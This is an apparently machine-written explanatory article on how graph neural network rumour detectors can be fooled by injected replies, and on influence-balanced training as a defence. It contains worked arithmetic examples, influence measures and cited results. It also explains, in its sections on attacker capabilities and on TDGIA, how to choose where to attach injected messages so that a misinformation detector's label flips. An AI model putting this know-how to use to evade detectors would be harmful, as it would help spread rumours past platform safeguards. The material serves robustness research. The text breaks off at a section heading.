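# Robustness of graph neural networks to injected nodes and messages, and influence-balanced training

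## Graph classifiers and the problem of added content

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of items, called nodes, and the links between them. Chemists use GNNs on molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. Misinformation researchers use them on social-media conversations, with posts as nodes and replies as links. A graph classifier is a GNN that gives one label to an entire graph, such as "rumour" for a conversation.

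The public can add to some of these graphs. Anyone with an account can reply to a post, and the reply becomes a node in the classifier's input. An attacker may therefore be able to change a label by adding a few well-placed nodes, without breaking into anything or altering what other people wrote. Researchers call this node injection, or message injection when the new nodes are written replies.

Research on robustness studies how far such additions can shift a classifier's output, and how to build or train the classifier so that they shift it less. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose one such method, influence-balanced training, in *SINCon*. Like many attacks, it assumes that a few nodes affect a prediction much more than the rest, and it trains the classifier to depend about equally on high-influence and low-influence nodes. Why this might help, and where it might not, depends on how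 a GNN gets from a graph to a label.

### From a conversation to a label

A hypothetical conversation of four messages can be drawn as a propagation tree, with the source post as the root and the three replies as its descendants.

| Message | Replies to | Text | Starting value | After one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (source post) | The Mill Road bridge has collapsed. | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | Has anyone confirmed this? | 0.6 | 0.3 |
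| 3 | 1 | False, I drove across it an hour ago. | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3 | Same here, it's open. | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Every node starts with a list of numbers, called its features, that represents its content. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers per message. Here each message gets one number, from 0 to 1, for how strongly it disputes the claim.

The GNN then updates each node's numbers from those of its neighbours, layer by layer. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) described at least eight earlier models as cases of a single scheme, with a message-passing phase followed by a readout phase. One layer of message passing looks like this:

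$$m_v^{t+1} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t\left(h_v^{t}, h_w^{t}, e_{vw}\right), \qquad h_v^{t+1} = U_t\left(h_v^{t}, m_v^{t+1}\right)$$

Here $h_v^t$ is the vector of node $v$ after $t$ layers, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{vw}$ is any information about the link between $v$ and $w$. The function $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U_t$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's own vector. Training sets the parameters of $M_t$ and $U_t$.

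In the bridge conversation, suppose the layer averages each node's value with its neighbours' values. The source post has messages 2 and 3 as neighbours, so its new value is (0 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5. Message 4 is two links away, so it would affect the source post only after a second layer. Each further layer extends the reach by one link.

A common choice in practice is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which computes a layer for all nodes at once:

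$$H_k = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H_{k-1} W_{k-1}\right)$$

The rows of $H_k$ are the node vectors after layer $k$, $W_{k-1}$ holds the trained weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $\hat{A}$ shows which nodes are linked. For an undirected graph, its entry for a link between $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the numbers of links $u$ and $v$ have, including each node's link to itself. How much one node's content contributes to another's vector therefore depends partly on how many links each node has.

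The last layer produces a vector for every node, but the task requires one label for the whole graph. The readout therefore combines all the node vectors into one graph vector, usually by taking their mean, sum or maximum. The result must not depend on the order of the nodes, since a graph has no first or last node. A final step, normally a softmax, turns the graph vector into a probability for each class. With a mean readout, the value for the bridge conversation is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.575. If anything above 0.5 means "rumour", the classifier labels the tree correctly.

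Now an attacker posts message 5, "Stay safe everyone, avoid the area", as a reply to the source post. It disputes nothing, so its starting value is 0. After one layer, the source post's value drops from 0.5 to 0.375, the new message stays at 0, and the mean falls to 0.435. The label flips to "non-rumour", although the attacker has not edited messages 1 to 4. If the attacker had posted the same words as a reply to message 3, the mean would have been 0.52 and the label would not have changed. The effect of an injected message therefore depends on both its words and where it attaches.

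### One label per node or one per graph

Much of the research on node injection concerns a different task, node classification. The input is typically one large network, such as papers linked by citations, and the GNN labels each node from that node's final vector, with no readout over the graph. The attacker typically wants to change the labels of certain nodes. In a two-layer GNN of the kind above, only content within two links of a node can affect its vector.

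In the bridge conversation, if the task were to label only message 2 after one layer, message 5 would make no difference unless the attacker placed it directly beneath message 2, which would otherwise stay at 0.3. The graph's label still changed because the readout includes every node, even the injected one. A mean readout limits this effect because each node contributes only $1/n$ of the average. One odd reply among a thousand therefore has little effect on the average unless message passing spreads its influence to many other nodes.

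Attacks and defences for node classification don't necessarily carry over to classifying whole graphs, and Zhang and colleagues tested influence-balanced training only on whole graphs. The two tasks aren't entirely separate, though. *Rumor Detection with Self-supervised Learning on Texts and Social Graph* (2022) treats rumour detection as graph classification but suggests, as future work, joining the separate propagation trees into one graph. In a joined graph, an injected reply might affect more than the conversation it belongs to.

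### Rumour detection as the test bed

Rumour detectors use replies because they carry evidence. In *Detecting rumors from microblogs with recurrent neural networks*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016) observed that people dispute a dubious claim by posting various cues over time, and they trained a detector to pick up how those posts change. Later detectors also used the structure of the conversation. But replies are also the part of the input that anyone can add to, so a defender who discarded them would remove the attack and lose much of the evidence too.

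*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) presents BiGCN, a detector built from two GCNs, one passing vectors down the tree from a message to its replies and the other passing them up. At each layer, BiGCN also appends the source post's vector to every node's vector. It then averages the node vectors for each direction and joins the two averages to predict the label.

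*Semantic Evolvement Enhanced Graph Autoencoder for Rumor Detection* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the detector GARD. Besides predicting labels, GARD is trained to reconstruct a reply's features from its parent's and the parent's from the reply's, and to fill in the features of a random quarter of the nodes from the tree around them. It also uses mean readouts.

Two details of these designs are relevant to robustness. When Bian and colleagues removed the step that appends the source post from their detector, accuracy fell, so relying more on a single node can make a detector more accurate on ordinary data. Like influence-balanced training, GARD hides nodes during training, but it picks them at random rather than by influence. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on both detectors and on a third, GACL, which is also trained with adversarial examples.

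Their experiments use two collections of propagation trees, one in English from Twitter and one in Chinese from the microblogging platform Weibo.

| | Twitter | Weibo |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation trees | 992 | 4,664 |
| Rumours | 498 | 2,313 |
| Non-rumours | 494 | 2,351 |
| Posts in total | 1,101,985 | 3,805,656 |
| Average posts per tree | 1,111 | 816 |
| Largest tree | 62,827 | 59,318 |
| Smallest tree | 10 | 10 |
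| Average time span per tree | 1,582.6 hours | 2,460.7 hours |

Tree sizes vary widely. One Twitter tree holds nearly 6% of all the Twitter posts, while the smallest trees have ten posts each. The time spans are also long, about 66 days on Twitter and 103 on Weibo. A platform that wants to stop a rumour can't wait that long, so Bian and colleagues and Tao and colleagues also tested their detectors on only the posts made before a deadline, which Tao and colleagues set between 10 minutes and two hours. Trees are smaller at that stage, so under a mean readout each added reply has a larger share of the result. Accuracy on complete trees may therefore understate how exposed an early-warning system would be to added replies.

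The published scores do not all come from the same data. The Weibo counts match those of Bian and colleagues, who report an accuracy of 0.961 for BiGCN there and call the two classes false and true rumours. The Twitter collection has 992 trees and two labels, whereas Bian and colleagues and Tao and colleagues used Twitter15 and Twitter16, which have 1,490 and 818 trees and four labels. BiGCN's 0.886 and GARD's 0.911 on Twitter15 are therefore weak evidence of how either model should score on the 992 trees.

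### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this setting can post replies, which requires only an account, but cannot edit or delete other users' posts. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024) argued in *Message Injection Attack on Rumor Detection under the Black-Box Evasion Setting* that this restriction is more realistic. They wrote that earlier attacks on rumour detectors relied on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, such as the ability to modify existing user data.

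Zhang and colleagues restrict the attacker to adding at most $\Delta$ messages to a tree, each with exactly one parent, as a reply has. Message injection is therefore more limited than general node injection, in which a new node can link to many existing nodes at once. In these experiments, the attacker only tries to make the detector classify rumours as non-rumours, not the reverse.

The budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of nodes, links or messages that the attacker may add. Zhang and colleagues set it at 50 messages per tree. Fifty replies would make up about 4% of an average Twitter tree after the attack, but five-sixths of a tree that began with ten posts. A fixed budget therefore lets the attacker change some trees only slightly but supply most of the messages in others, and an average over the whole test set combines both cases.

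Attacks also differ in when they happen. A test-time attack, or evasion, changes only the graph to be classified and leaves the trained classifier alone. A poisoning attack plants manipulated examples in the training data so that the trained classifier is faulty. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger pattern and false labels to a small part of the training data, and the trained classifier then gives graphs that contain the trigger the label the attacker chose. Luo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues study message injection as a test-time attack. If a platform retrained its detector on recent conversations, the same injected replies could in principle both evade the current detector and poison the retrained one.

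Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the classifier's design and trained parameters, and can calculate how the output responds to any change in the input. A black-box attacker has neither, and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The attacker may not even know the graph, because fake-news detectors construct their graphs in different ways. *A general black box adversarial attack* (2024) raises this objection to classical attacks, which need one specific table of links, and instead simulates how users share content.

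An attacker without white-box access to the classifier under attack (the target model) can train a substitute (the surrogate model), prepare the attack on that, and hope that it also works on the target. Luo and colleagues count a suitable choice of surrogate among the assumptions they find impractical. Zhang and colleagues use Luo and colleagues' attack but prepare it on a surrogate. They use BiGCN, GACL and GARD each as surrogate and as target, which makes nine pairings. In three of these, the surrogate and the target are the same detector, which is a generous assumption about what an outsider knows.

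### Two measures of accuracy

Experiments report clean accuracy, the share of unattacked inputs labelled correctly, and accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs labelled correctly after the attack. Neither is of much use alone. A classifier that labelled every input "rumour" would have the same accuracy before and after any injection, but on a test set split evenly between two classes that accuracy would be only 0.5.

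Accuracy under attack also has a floor when the attacker alters only one class. Suppose a test set has 100 rumours and 100 non-rumours, and the detector gets 90 of each right, for a clean accuracy of 0.90. The attacker adds replies only to the rumours. If 40 of the 90 correct rumour labels flip, accuracy under attack is (50 + 90) / 200 = 0.70. If all 90 flip, it is still 0.45, because the detector still gets 90 non-rumours right. Both collections are split almost evenly, so an accuracy under attack somewhat below 0.5 can mean that practically every rumour evaded detection.

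## How a node's influence is measured, and why uneven influence is a weakness

In the bridge conversation, the injected message flipped the label when it replied to the source post but not when it replied to message 3. To exploit such differences, an attacker needs to rank the nodes by influence before posting. A defender who wants to even out influence also needs a ranking, as well as a way to check that influence has become more even. Several methods can produce this ranking, and they may place different nodes at the top.

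### Gradient, occlusion and degree

One way is to calculate how fast the output changes when a node's content changes slightly. Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, score the words of a sentence like this. With nodes in place of words, their formula becomes

$$I_{\text{grad}}(u) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_y(G)}{\partial h_u^{0}} \right\rVert_2$$

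where $z_y(G)$ is the classifier's score for the true class $y$ before the softmax, and $h_u^0$ is the starting vector of node $u$. The derivative has one entry per feature, and the double bars stand for its length as a vector. Only someone with the trained parameters can calculate this directly, but a single backward pass through the network gives the score of every node.

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines one node's influence on another in much the same way. The influence of node A on node B is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the derivative of B's final vector with respect to A's starting vector.

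Occlusion means hiding a node and seeing how much confidence the classifier loses:

$$I_{\text{occ}}(u) = P(y \mid G) - P(y \mid G_{\setminus u})$$

Here $P(y \mid G)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class, and $G_{\setminus u}$ is the graph with node $u$ hidden. Zhan and colleagues credit the technique to Zeiler and Fergus (2014), and note that two well-known attacks on text classifiers use it to choose which words to replace. It doesn't need access to the classifier's parameters, so a black-box attacker who can submit inputs and see probabilities can use it. It requires one extra prediction per node, or 1,111 for the average Twitter tree.

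The degree-based influence score needs only the graph. Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$I_{\text{deg}}(u) = \sqrt{d_u\, d_v}, \qquad v \in N(u) \cup \{u\}$$

where $d_u$ is the degree of $u$, the number of links it has. They reason, citing Luo and colleagues, that a message has more influence on the graph vector when it and its neighbours attract more replies and reposts. But the formula gives a separate value for each neighbour $v$, and Zhang and colleagues do not say how to combine them. Someone implementing the method could take the sum, the mean or the maximum. The published version calls $d$ "degree centrality", which often means the number of links divided by the largest possible number. That would rescale every score in a tree by the same factor and leave the ranking alone, so it doesn't settle the matter.

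The bridge conversation is small enough to work out all three scores by hand. In the table, we treat the final value, 0.575, as the classifier's confidence in "rumour". We hide a message by setting its starting value to 0, and we use the maximum for the degree-based score.

| Message | Starting value | Gradient | Occlusion | Degree-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source post) | 0 | 0.292 | 0 | 2 |
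| 2 | 0.6 | 0.208 | 0.125 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.292 | 0.263 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.208 | 0.188 | 1.41 |

The source post ties for first by gradient and by degree, but it comes last by occlusion because its value is already 0, so hiding it changes nothing. The gradient measures how much the post's content could matter if it changed, while occlusion measures how much its present content matters.

The result of occlusion also depends on how a message is hidden. Blanking message 2 lowers the result from 0.575 to 0.45, but deleting the message and its link raises it from 0.575 to 0.65, because the source post then averages over fewer neighbours and message 3 counts for more. The same message can therefore seem to support or oppose the label. Zhan and colleagues delete words, whereas Zhang and colleagues mask nodes.

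*Graph CAM*, a score for classifiers of whole graphs, is computed at the output end of the network instead. As *Revisiting Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2022) describes, it multiplies each node's vector after a layer by the output weights of a class, which gives each node separate scores for "rumour" and "non-rumour". These vectors already contain content from the node's neighbours, so the node with the highest score may not be the one whose input has the most effect. In the bridge conversation, message 4 has the highest value after one layer (0.9) and contributes most to the mean, but hiding message 3 has the most effect. An attacker who edits or adds content at the input therefore needs a score measured at the input.

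### A source post with eight replies

To measure how much a well-connected node contributes, suppose a source post has eight replies, none of which has a reply of its own. Suppose also that the GNN is linear, meaning it leaves out the non-linear function $\sigma$. After $k$ layers, the node vectors are $\hat{A}^k H_0 W$, where $H_0$ holds the starting vectors and $W$ is the product of the trained weight matrices. *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies* (2025) uses this simplification to show that $W$ cancels out of relative influence, leaving only entries of a power of the link matrix. With a mean readout, a node's share of the total weight is its column sum in $\hat{A}^k$ divided by the sum of all the entries.

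Counting each node's link to itself, the source post has 9 links and each reply has 2. With the usual GCN weights, known as symmetric normalisation, the entries of $\hat{A}$ are:

- 1/9 = 0.111 from the source post to itself
- 1/√(9 × 2) = 0.236 between the source post and a reply
- 1/2 = 0.5 from a reply to itself

The source post's column adds up to 0.111 + 8 × 0.236 = 1.997, and each reply's column adds up to 0.236 + 0.5 = 0.736. The nine columns total 7.882. The source post therefore holds 25.3% of the weight and each reply holds 9.3%, compared with 11.1% each if the shares were equal.

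A second layer applies the same matrix again. The source post's column sum becomes 1.997 × 0.111 + 8 × 0.736 × 0.236 = 1.609, and each reply's becomes 1.997 × 0.236 + 0.736 × 0.5 = 0.838. The source post's share is now 19.3%, and each reply's is 10.1%. Adding more layers doesn't make the shares equal. The source post's share rises to 21.6% with a third layer and eventually settles near 21%.

These shares depend heavily on how the layer weights its links:

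| How a node combines its neighbours | Source post, one layer | Each reply, one layer | Source post, two layers | Each reply, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric normalisation, $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ | 25.3% | 9.3% | 19.3% | 10.1% |
| Plain average, $1/d_v$ for receiving node $v$ | 45.7% | 6.8% | 32.2% | 8.5% |
| Plain sum, 1 per link | 36.0% | 8.0% | 22.1% | 9.7% |

The plain average gives the source post the largest share because each reply averages only itself and the source post, so the source post supplies half of every reply's new vector. Xu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For a GCN that averages, node B's expected share of the influence on node A equals the probability that a random walk starting at A, with one step per layer, ends at B. The proof assumes that every path through the network is active with the same probability. This is not strictly true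 of a trained network, but their plots for trained GCNs were still close to the random-walk prediction.

The degree-based influence score ranks the nodes in this tree correctly, with the source post first, but it is much less reliable as a measure of how much more influence the source post has than a reply. With only ordinary links counted, the source post's score is 8 times a reply's when the values for a node's neighbours are summed, 2.8 times when the maximum is used, and 1.8 times when the mean is used. The true ratio under symmetric normalisation is 2.7 after one layer and 1.9 after two.

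The degree-based score can also rank messages in the wrong order. If one of the eight replies receives a reply of its own, making ten messages, the nested reply scores lower than every other message by sum, mean or maximum, because its parent has few links. Yet after one layer it holds 10.2% of the weight, compared with 8.2% for each of the seven plain replies. A link carries a weight of $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$ in the network, while the score uses the inverse, $\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. A reply to a busy post therefore scores higher because the post has many other replies, even though those replies reduce the weight of its link in the network. After two layers the difference almost disappears (9.0% against 8.9%).

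In influence-balanced training, Zhang and colleagues mask the 10% of nodes with the highest degree-based scores and the 10% with the lowest. In a ten-message tree, the bottom 10% is one node. Here it would be the nested reply, even though that reply is the third-largest contributor after one layer.

### Influence and successful attacks

The nodes with the highest influence scores aren't necessarily the best ones to attack, even when the scores are accurate. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) tested this on node classification in citation networks. The attacker could alter the features of 1% of the nodes, but not those of the best-connected nodes. Ma, Ding and Mei ranked nodes by column sum, as in the star example but with the averaging matrix. They had proved that, under certain assumptions, this sum is proportional to the expected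 rise in the classifier's loss.

When Ma and colleagues attacked the nodes with the highest column sums, the loss did rise, much more than when they picked nodes by degree. But accuracy fell less in one version of the experiment, where the attacker could not touch the top 10% of nodes by degree. The target was a seven-layer jumping knowledge network (the design by Xu and colleagues, which combines vectors from several layers) on a dataset called Cora. Accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.2% when they attacked the nodes with the highest column sums, to 68.8% when they attacked random nodes, and to 60.7% when they picked by degree.

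Ma and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns. High-influence nodes are often close together and cause errors in the same few nodes. Once a node is misclassified, attacking it further raises the loss without adding an error. When they corrected for this by skipping the neighbours of nodes they had already chosen and ignoring nodes they expected to be misclassified already, accuracy fell to 52.7%.

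A graph classifier gives each tree only one label, so an attacker can't waste effort on overlapping victims within a tree. But loss can still rise without causing more errors, since extra loss doesn't help the attacker once the label has flipped. It is reasonable to assume that attackers gain most by targeting the most influential nodes, but this needs to be tested against random placement each time.

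### Checking whether influence has become more even

The "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC) measures turn occlusion into a check on the whole classifier. Zhan and colleagues use them on sentences. They rank the words by gradient, remove the most important one, then the top two, and so on up to $K$ words, and add up the losses of confidence:

$$\text{AOPC}_{\text{Comp}} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[P(y \mid X) - P(y \mid X^{\text{imp}}_{/k})\Big]$$

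Here $X$ is the full sentence and $X^{\text{imp}}_{/k}$ is the sentence without its $k$ most important words. A second measure, AOPC-Suff, is the same except that it removes the $k$ least important words. AOPC-Diff, the difference between the two measures, is the gap in influence, and a smaller value means more even influence. Zhan and colleagues set $K$ at 40% of the sentence's length.

For the bridge conversation, with $K = 2$ and messages ranked by occlusion, blanking message 3 gives a loss of 0.263, and blanking messages 3 and 4 together gives a loss of 0.45. AOPC-Comp is therefore (0.263 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.24. Blanking message 1 gives a loss of 0, and blanking messages 1 and 2 together gives a loss of 0.125, so AOPC-Suff is 0.04. The difference is about 0.20.

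Zhan and colleagues developed a training method called SIWCon to shrink this gap for words, and influence-balanced training adapts it to graphs. Their results for the language model BERT on film reviews, under an attack called DeepWordBug, include a version that drops random words during training instead of choosing them by influence:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | AOPC-Comp | AOPC-Suff | AOPC-Diff |
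|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.1% | 9.7% | 0.064 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Random words dropped | 86.5% | 38.7% | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Words dropped by influence | 85.5% | 60.3% | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

More even influence goes with higher accuracy under attack here, as expected from the theory. But random dropping achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in the gap and only a little over half of the gain in accuracy under attack, so the size of the gap can't fully explain the gain. The relationship is even weaker across models. On the IMDB film reviews, the gap for an LSTM, an older type of language model, fell from 0.064 to 0.007, the largest reduction in this comparison of ordinary training with and without SIWCon. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug rose from 0.3% to 15.7%, a much smaller gain than BERT's.

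AOPC-Diff can also shrink because unimportant words gain influence, which is undesirable. When Zhan and colleagues added SIWCon to adversarial training of the TextCNN network on IMDB, AOPC-Diff fell from 0.068 to 0.024. The influence of important words rose slightly, from 0.108 to 0.112, while that of unimportant words, measured by AOPC-Suff, rose from 0.040 to 0.088. This leaves the classifier with more weak spots than before, even if they are more alike. A classifier that ignored its input would have an AOPC-Diff of zero. Anyone using AOPC-Diff therefore needs to report its two components and the clean accuracy as well.

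Zhang and colleagues define their training goal similarly, as the difference between the confidence lost by masking high-influence nodes and that lost by masking low-influence ones. Their preprint gives accuracies but no measurements of this difference after training, so it doesn't show directly that influence in their detectors became more even.

### The case for equal weights

The basic argument for balance is easy to prove in a simplified setting. Let a classifier compute a weighted average $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$ of $n$ messages, where each value $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. An attacker who takes over $k$ messages can shift $s$ by at most the combined weight of those messages. The worst choice for the defender is the $k$ heaviest:

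$$W_k = w_{(1)} + w_{(2)} + \dots + w_{(k)} \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n}$$

The inequality holds because the average of the $k$ largest weights is at least the average of all $n$ weights, which is $1/n$. For any $k < n$, the two sides are equal only when all the weights are equal. So for a fixed total, equal weights minimise the worst-case damage.

In the star-shaped tree with one layer, an attacker who takes over the source post and one reply controls 34.7% of the weight. With equal weights, two messages would hold 22.2%. If the tree's score is 0.3 above the threshold, an attacker may succeed with two messages against the uneven classifier but needs at least three against the balanced one.

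Security researchers made this argument about spam filters and malware detectors well before anyone applied it to graphs. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes an earlier measure called weight evenness, whose rationale is that a robust classifier should not change its decision when someone modifies only a few features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) gets to the same place by limiting how sensitive a linear classifier is to changes in its features. For such a classifier,

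$$|w \cdot x' - w \cdot x| \;\le\; \max_i |w_i| \cdot \sum_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

so lowering the largest weight lowers the most that an attacker can gain per unit of change.

Some evidence also extends beyond linear classifiers. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) compared five malware classifiers, linear and non-linear, on two datasets in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* Their attacker could add features to an app, such as unused permissions or code that never runs, but could not remove any, which is fairly close to adding replies. They found a strong connection between how evenly a classifier relies on its features and how well it withstands the attack.

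The connection held when they measured reliance by multiplying the gradient by the feature's value or by using integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, but it did not hold reliably for the plain gradient. In the bridge conversation, the plain gradient gives a high score to a source post whose value is 0, which suggests one reason for caution. Multiplying the gradients in that table by the starting values gives exactly the occlusion scores, as it must in any linear model where hiding an input means setting it to 0.

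Balanced influence is the right defense only against an attacker who can make large changes to a few inputs. If the attacker can instead change every feature of a linear classifier by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the most they can shift the result is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which depends on the total size of the weights and not on how it is spread across features. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) found that training against this kind of attack tends to make a classifier rely on fewer features, the opposite of balance. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) likewise links the best way to constrain the weights to the kind of attack the defender expects.

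### What changes when the attacker adds messages

The proof above assumes that the attacker takes over existing messages. In message injection they add new ones, and equal weights then work differently. If $m$ injected messages join $n$ original ones and all have equal weight, the attacker holds

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

of the vote. With a budget of 50, that gives the same shares as before, five-sixths of a ten-post tree but only about 4% of an average Twitter tree. No amount of balancing changes this fraction, unless the classifier can tell injected messages from genuine ones and give them less weight.

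Suppose every original message has a value of 0.8, every injected one has a value of 0, and a tree is labelled a rumour if the mean is above 0.5. The label flips once the number of injected messages, $m$, reaches $0.6n$, where $n$ is the number of original messages, so 50 injected messages are enough to flip any tree of up to 83 posts. In the average Twitter tree, they would only lower the score from 0.80 to 0.77.

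Giving every node equal influence can help an attacker who injects replies. Injected replies usually start with no replies of their own, and in the star-shaped tree such messages have less than an equal share of the weight. If an attacker adds 50 replies to a source post that already has eight, the new replies hold 75% of the weight after one layer with symmetric normalisation, and 80% after two. With equal weights they would hold 50/59, or 85%.

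Influence-balanced training probably helps against injected messages because an injected reply affects the result by two routes, and the training can weaken one of them. The reply has its own vector in the readout, and it also changes the vector of the post it replies to. In the star-shaped tree with a single injected reply, about 31% of that reply's contribution goes through the source post. A trained network isn't limited to plain averages, and its later layers may depend on the source post's vector far more than on the rest. The second route would then matter much more, and training the network to rely less on the source post's vector would weaken it. But the first route would remain, and its effect grows with the number of messages.

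### Means, medians and the breakdown point

The breakdown point, a standard measure of robustness in statistics, is the smallest share of values that someone must corrupt to move an average arbitrarily far. For a mean of $n$ unrestricted values it is $1/n$, which is close to zero in a large sample, because changing one value enough can move the mean any distance. For a median it is about one half, because the middle value stays within the range of the genuine values as long as those are in the majority.

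Equal weights minimise the damage that corrupted values of limited size can do to a mean, but they don't raise its breakdown point, because a single unbounded value can still move the mean arbitrarily far. Node vectors may not be confined to a fixed range like the 0-to-1 scale used here, so limiting how extreme any single vector can be may matter as much as equalising the weights.

A median often withstands injected messages better than a mean. Take ten genuine messages that all have a value of 0.8. Six injected zeros bring the mean down to 0.5, and a seventh takes it below. The median stays at 0.8 until there are ten zeros, enough to match the genuine messages. Some GNNs use median-type aggregation inside the network for this reason. But an attacker with a budget of 50 messages can still outnumber the genuine ones in any tree of fewer than 50 posts.

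A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee that the label won't change. If six of the ten messages have a value of 0.8 and the other four have 0.2, three injected zeros move the median from 0.8 to 0.2, even though all the values are ordinary. When the genuine messages are almost evenly split, a few injected ones are enough to move the median from one group to the other.

### When the source post is the best evidence

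Weighting all messages equally is a drawback if some are more informative than others, as the source post seems to be for Bian and colleagues' detector.

A made-up example illustrates how much accuracy can be lost. Suppose each message is an independent vote on whether the claim is a rumour. The source post's wording points to the right answer 90% of the time, and each of eight replies does so 60% of the time. The most accurate way to combine the votes is to weight each by $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is its chance of being right, so the source post counts as much as about 5.4 replies. An attacker then adds four replies that always vote the wrong way, and the weights stay the same.

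| Voting rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with four injected replies |
|---|---|---|
| All messages equal | 80% | 29% |
| Source post counts for 5.4 replies | 90% | 74% |
| Source post only | 90% | 90% |

Equal votes do worse than the source post alone even without an attack, because eight mediocre votes often outvote one good one. The gap is much larger under attack, because the attacker can't edit the source post but can add replies and so gain a share of any weight spread over them.

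The result depends on the numbers chosen. If each reply were right 70% of the time, equal votes would be right 93% of the time without an attack, more often than the source post alone. The example also assumes that the attacker can't control the source post, but the person who starts a rumour can choose how to word it. And in a GNN, injected replies alter the source post's vector through message passing, so a classifier that relies heavily on that vector relies partly on the replies as well as on the source post's words. A design that keeps a separate copy of the post's original features would have the protection in the table, but one that relies on the vector after message passing could be easier to attack than a balanced classifier.

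## How attackers add nodes and messages

In the bridge conversation, one injected reply was enough to flip the label. In general, an attacker has three choices to make: how many nodes to add, where to link them and what they should contain. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, write these choices as an enlargement of the two matrices that describe a graph:

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & V \\ V^{\top} & B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_I \end{bmatrix}$$

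The matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 everywhere else, and $X$ has one row of features per node. The attacker can't change either matrix, but chooses the links between injected and original nodes ($V$), the links among the injected nodes ($B$), and the injected nodes' features ($X_I$). In the bridge conversation, $V$ is the single column (1, 0, 0, 0), because message 5 replies to message 1, while $B$ and $X_I$ are both 0.

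Zou and colleagues study node classification, so their attacker tries to minimise the number of target nodes that the GNN labels correctly, within three limits:

$$N_I \le b, \qquad \deg(v) \le d, \qquad \lVert X_I \rVert \le \Delta_F$$

The attacker can inject only a limited number of nodes, with limits on how many links each one has and how large its features are. In a propagation tree, each injected reply can link to only one parent.

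Even then, there are far too many options to try them all. The first reply injected into a tree of $n$ posts can go in $n$ places, and the next can go in $n + 1$, since it can also reply to the first. For the average Twitter tree and a budget of 50, there are more than $10^{152}$ arrangements, not counting the choice of text for each reply. Attack methods differ mainly in how they shorten this search.

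### Links to poorly connected nodes

Zou and colleagues' attack, TDGIA, chooses the links before the content. It scores each target node $v$ by

$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\, d}} + \frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ set the balance between the terms. The first term is the weight an injected neighbour would have in a GCN, and the second is its weight in a GNN that takes plain averages. If $d$ is 100, a target with one link gets 0.1 from the first fraction and 1 from the second (taking $k_1 = k_2 = 1$), while a target with 100 links gets 0.01 from each. TDGIA therefore prefers poorly connected nodes, where few genuine neighbours dilute the injected one. It also gives priority to nodes that the surrogate model still labels correctly, which avoids some of the waste that Ma, Ding and Mei found when an attacker keeps hitting nodes that are already misclassified.

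TDGIA chooses the injected nodes' features by following the surrogate model's gradients. It minimises $\max(r + \ln p, 0)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This loss is flat once $p$ falls below $e^{-r}$. Minimising $\ln p$ itself would be unstable, because its gradient, $1/p$, grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, and the optimisation would concentrate on nodes that are already misclassified.

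Zou and colleagues tested TDGIA on a citation network from KDD-CUP 2020, a competition in attacking and defending GNNs. The network had 659,574 papers, of which 50,000 were targets, and the attacker could add 500 nodes. Against the 12 best defences from the competition, TDGIA lowered weighted accuracy, an average that gives the most robust defences the most weight, from 68.57% to 60.49%. The best attack submitted to the competition had lowered it to 64.87%. Choosing links by the score did nearly twice as much damage as simpler ways of placing them.

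This 2021 result was against defences from 2020. Zou and colleagues capped each injected node at 88 links because many of the defences filtered out nodes with close to 100. The 500 injected nodes could therefore add up to 44,000 links, nearly one for every target, whereas 500 replies injected into a propagation tree add only 500 links.

### One node for each target

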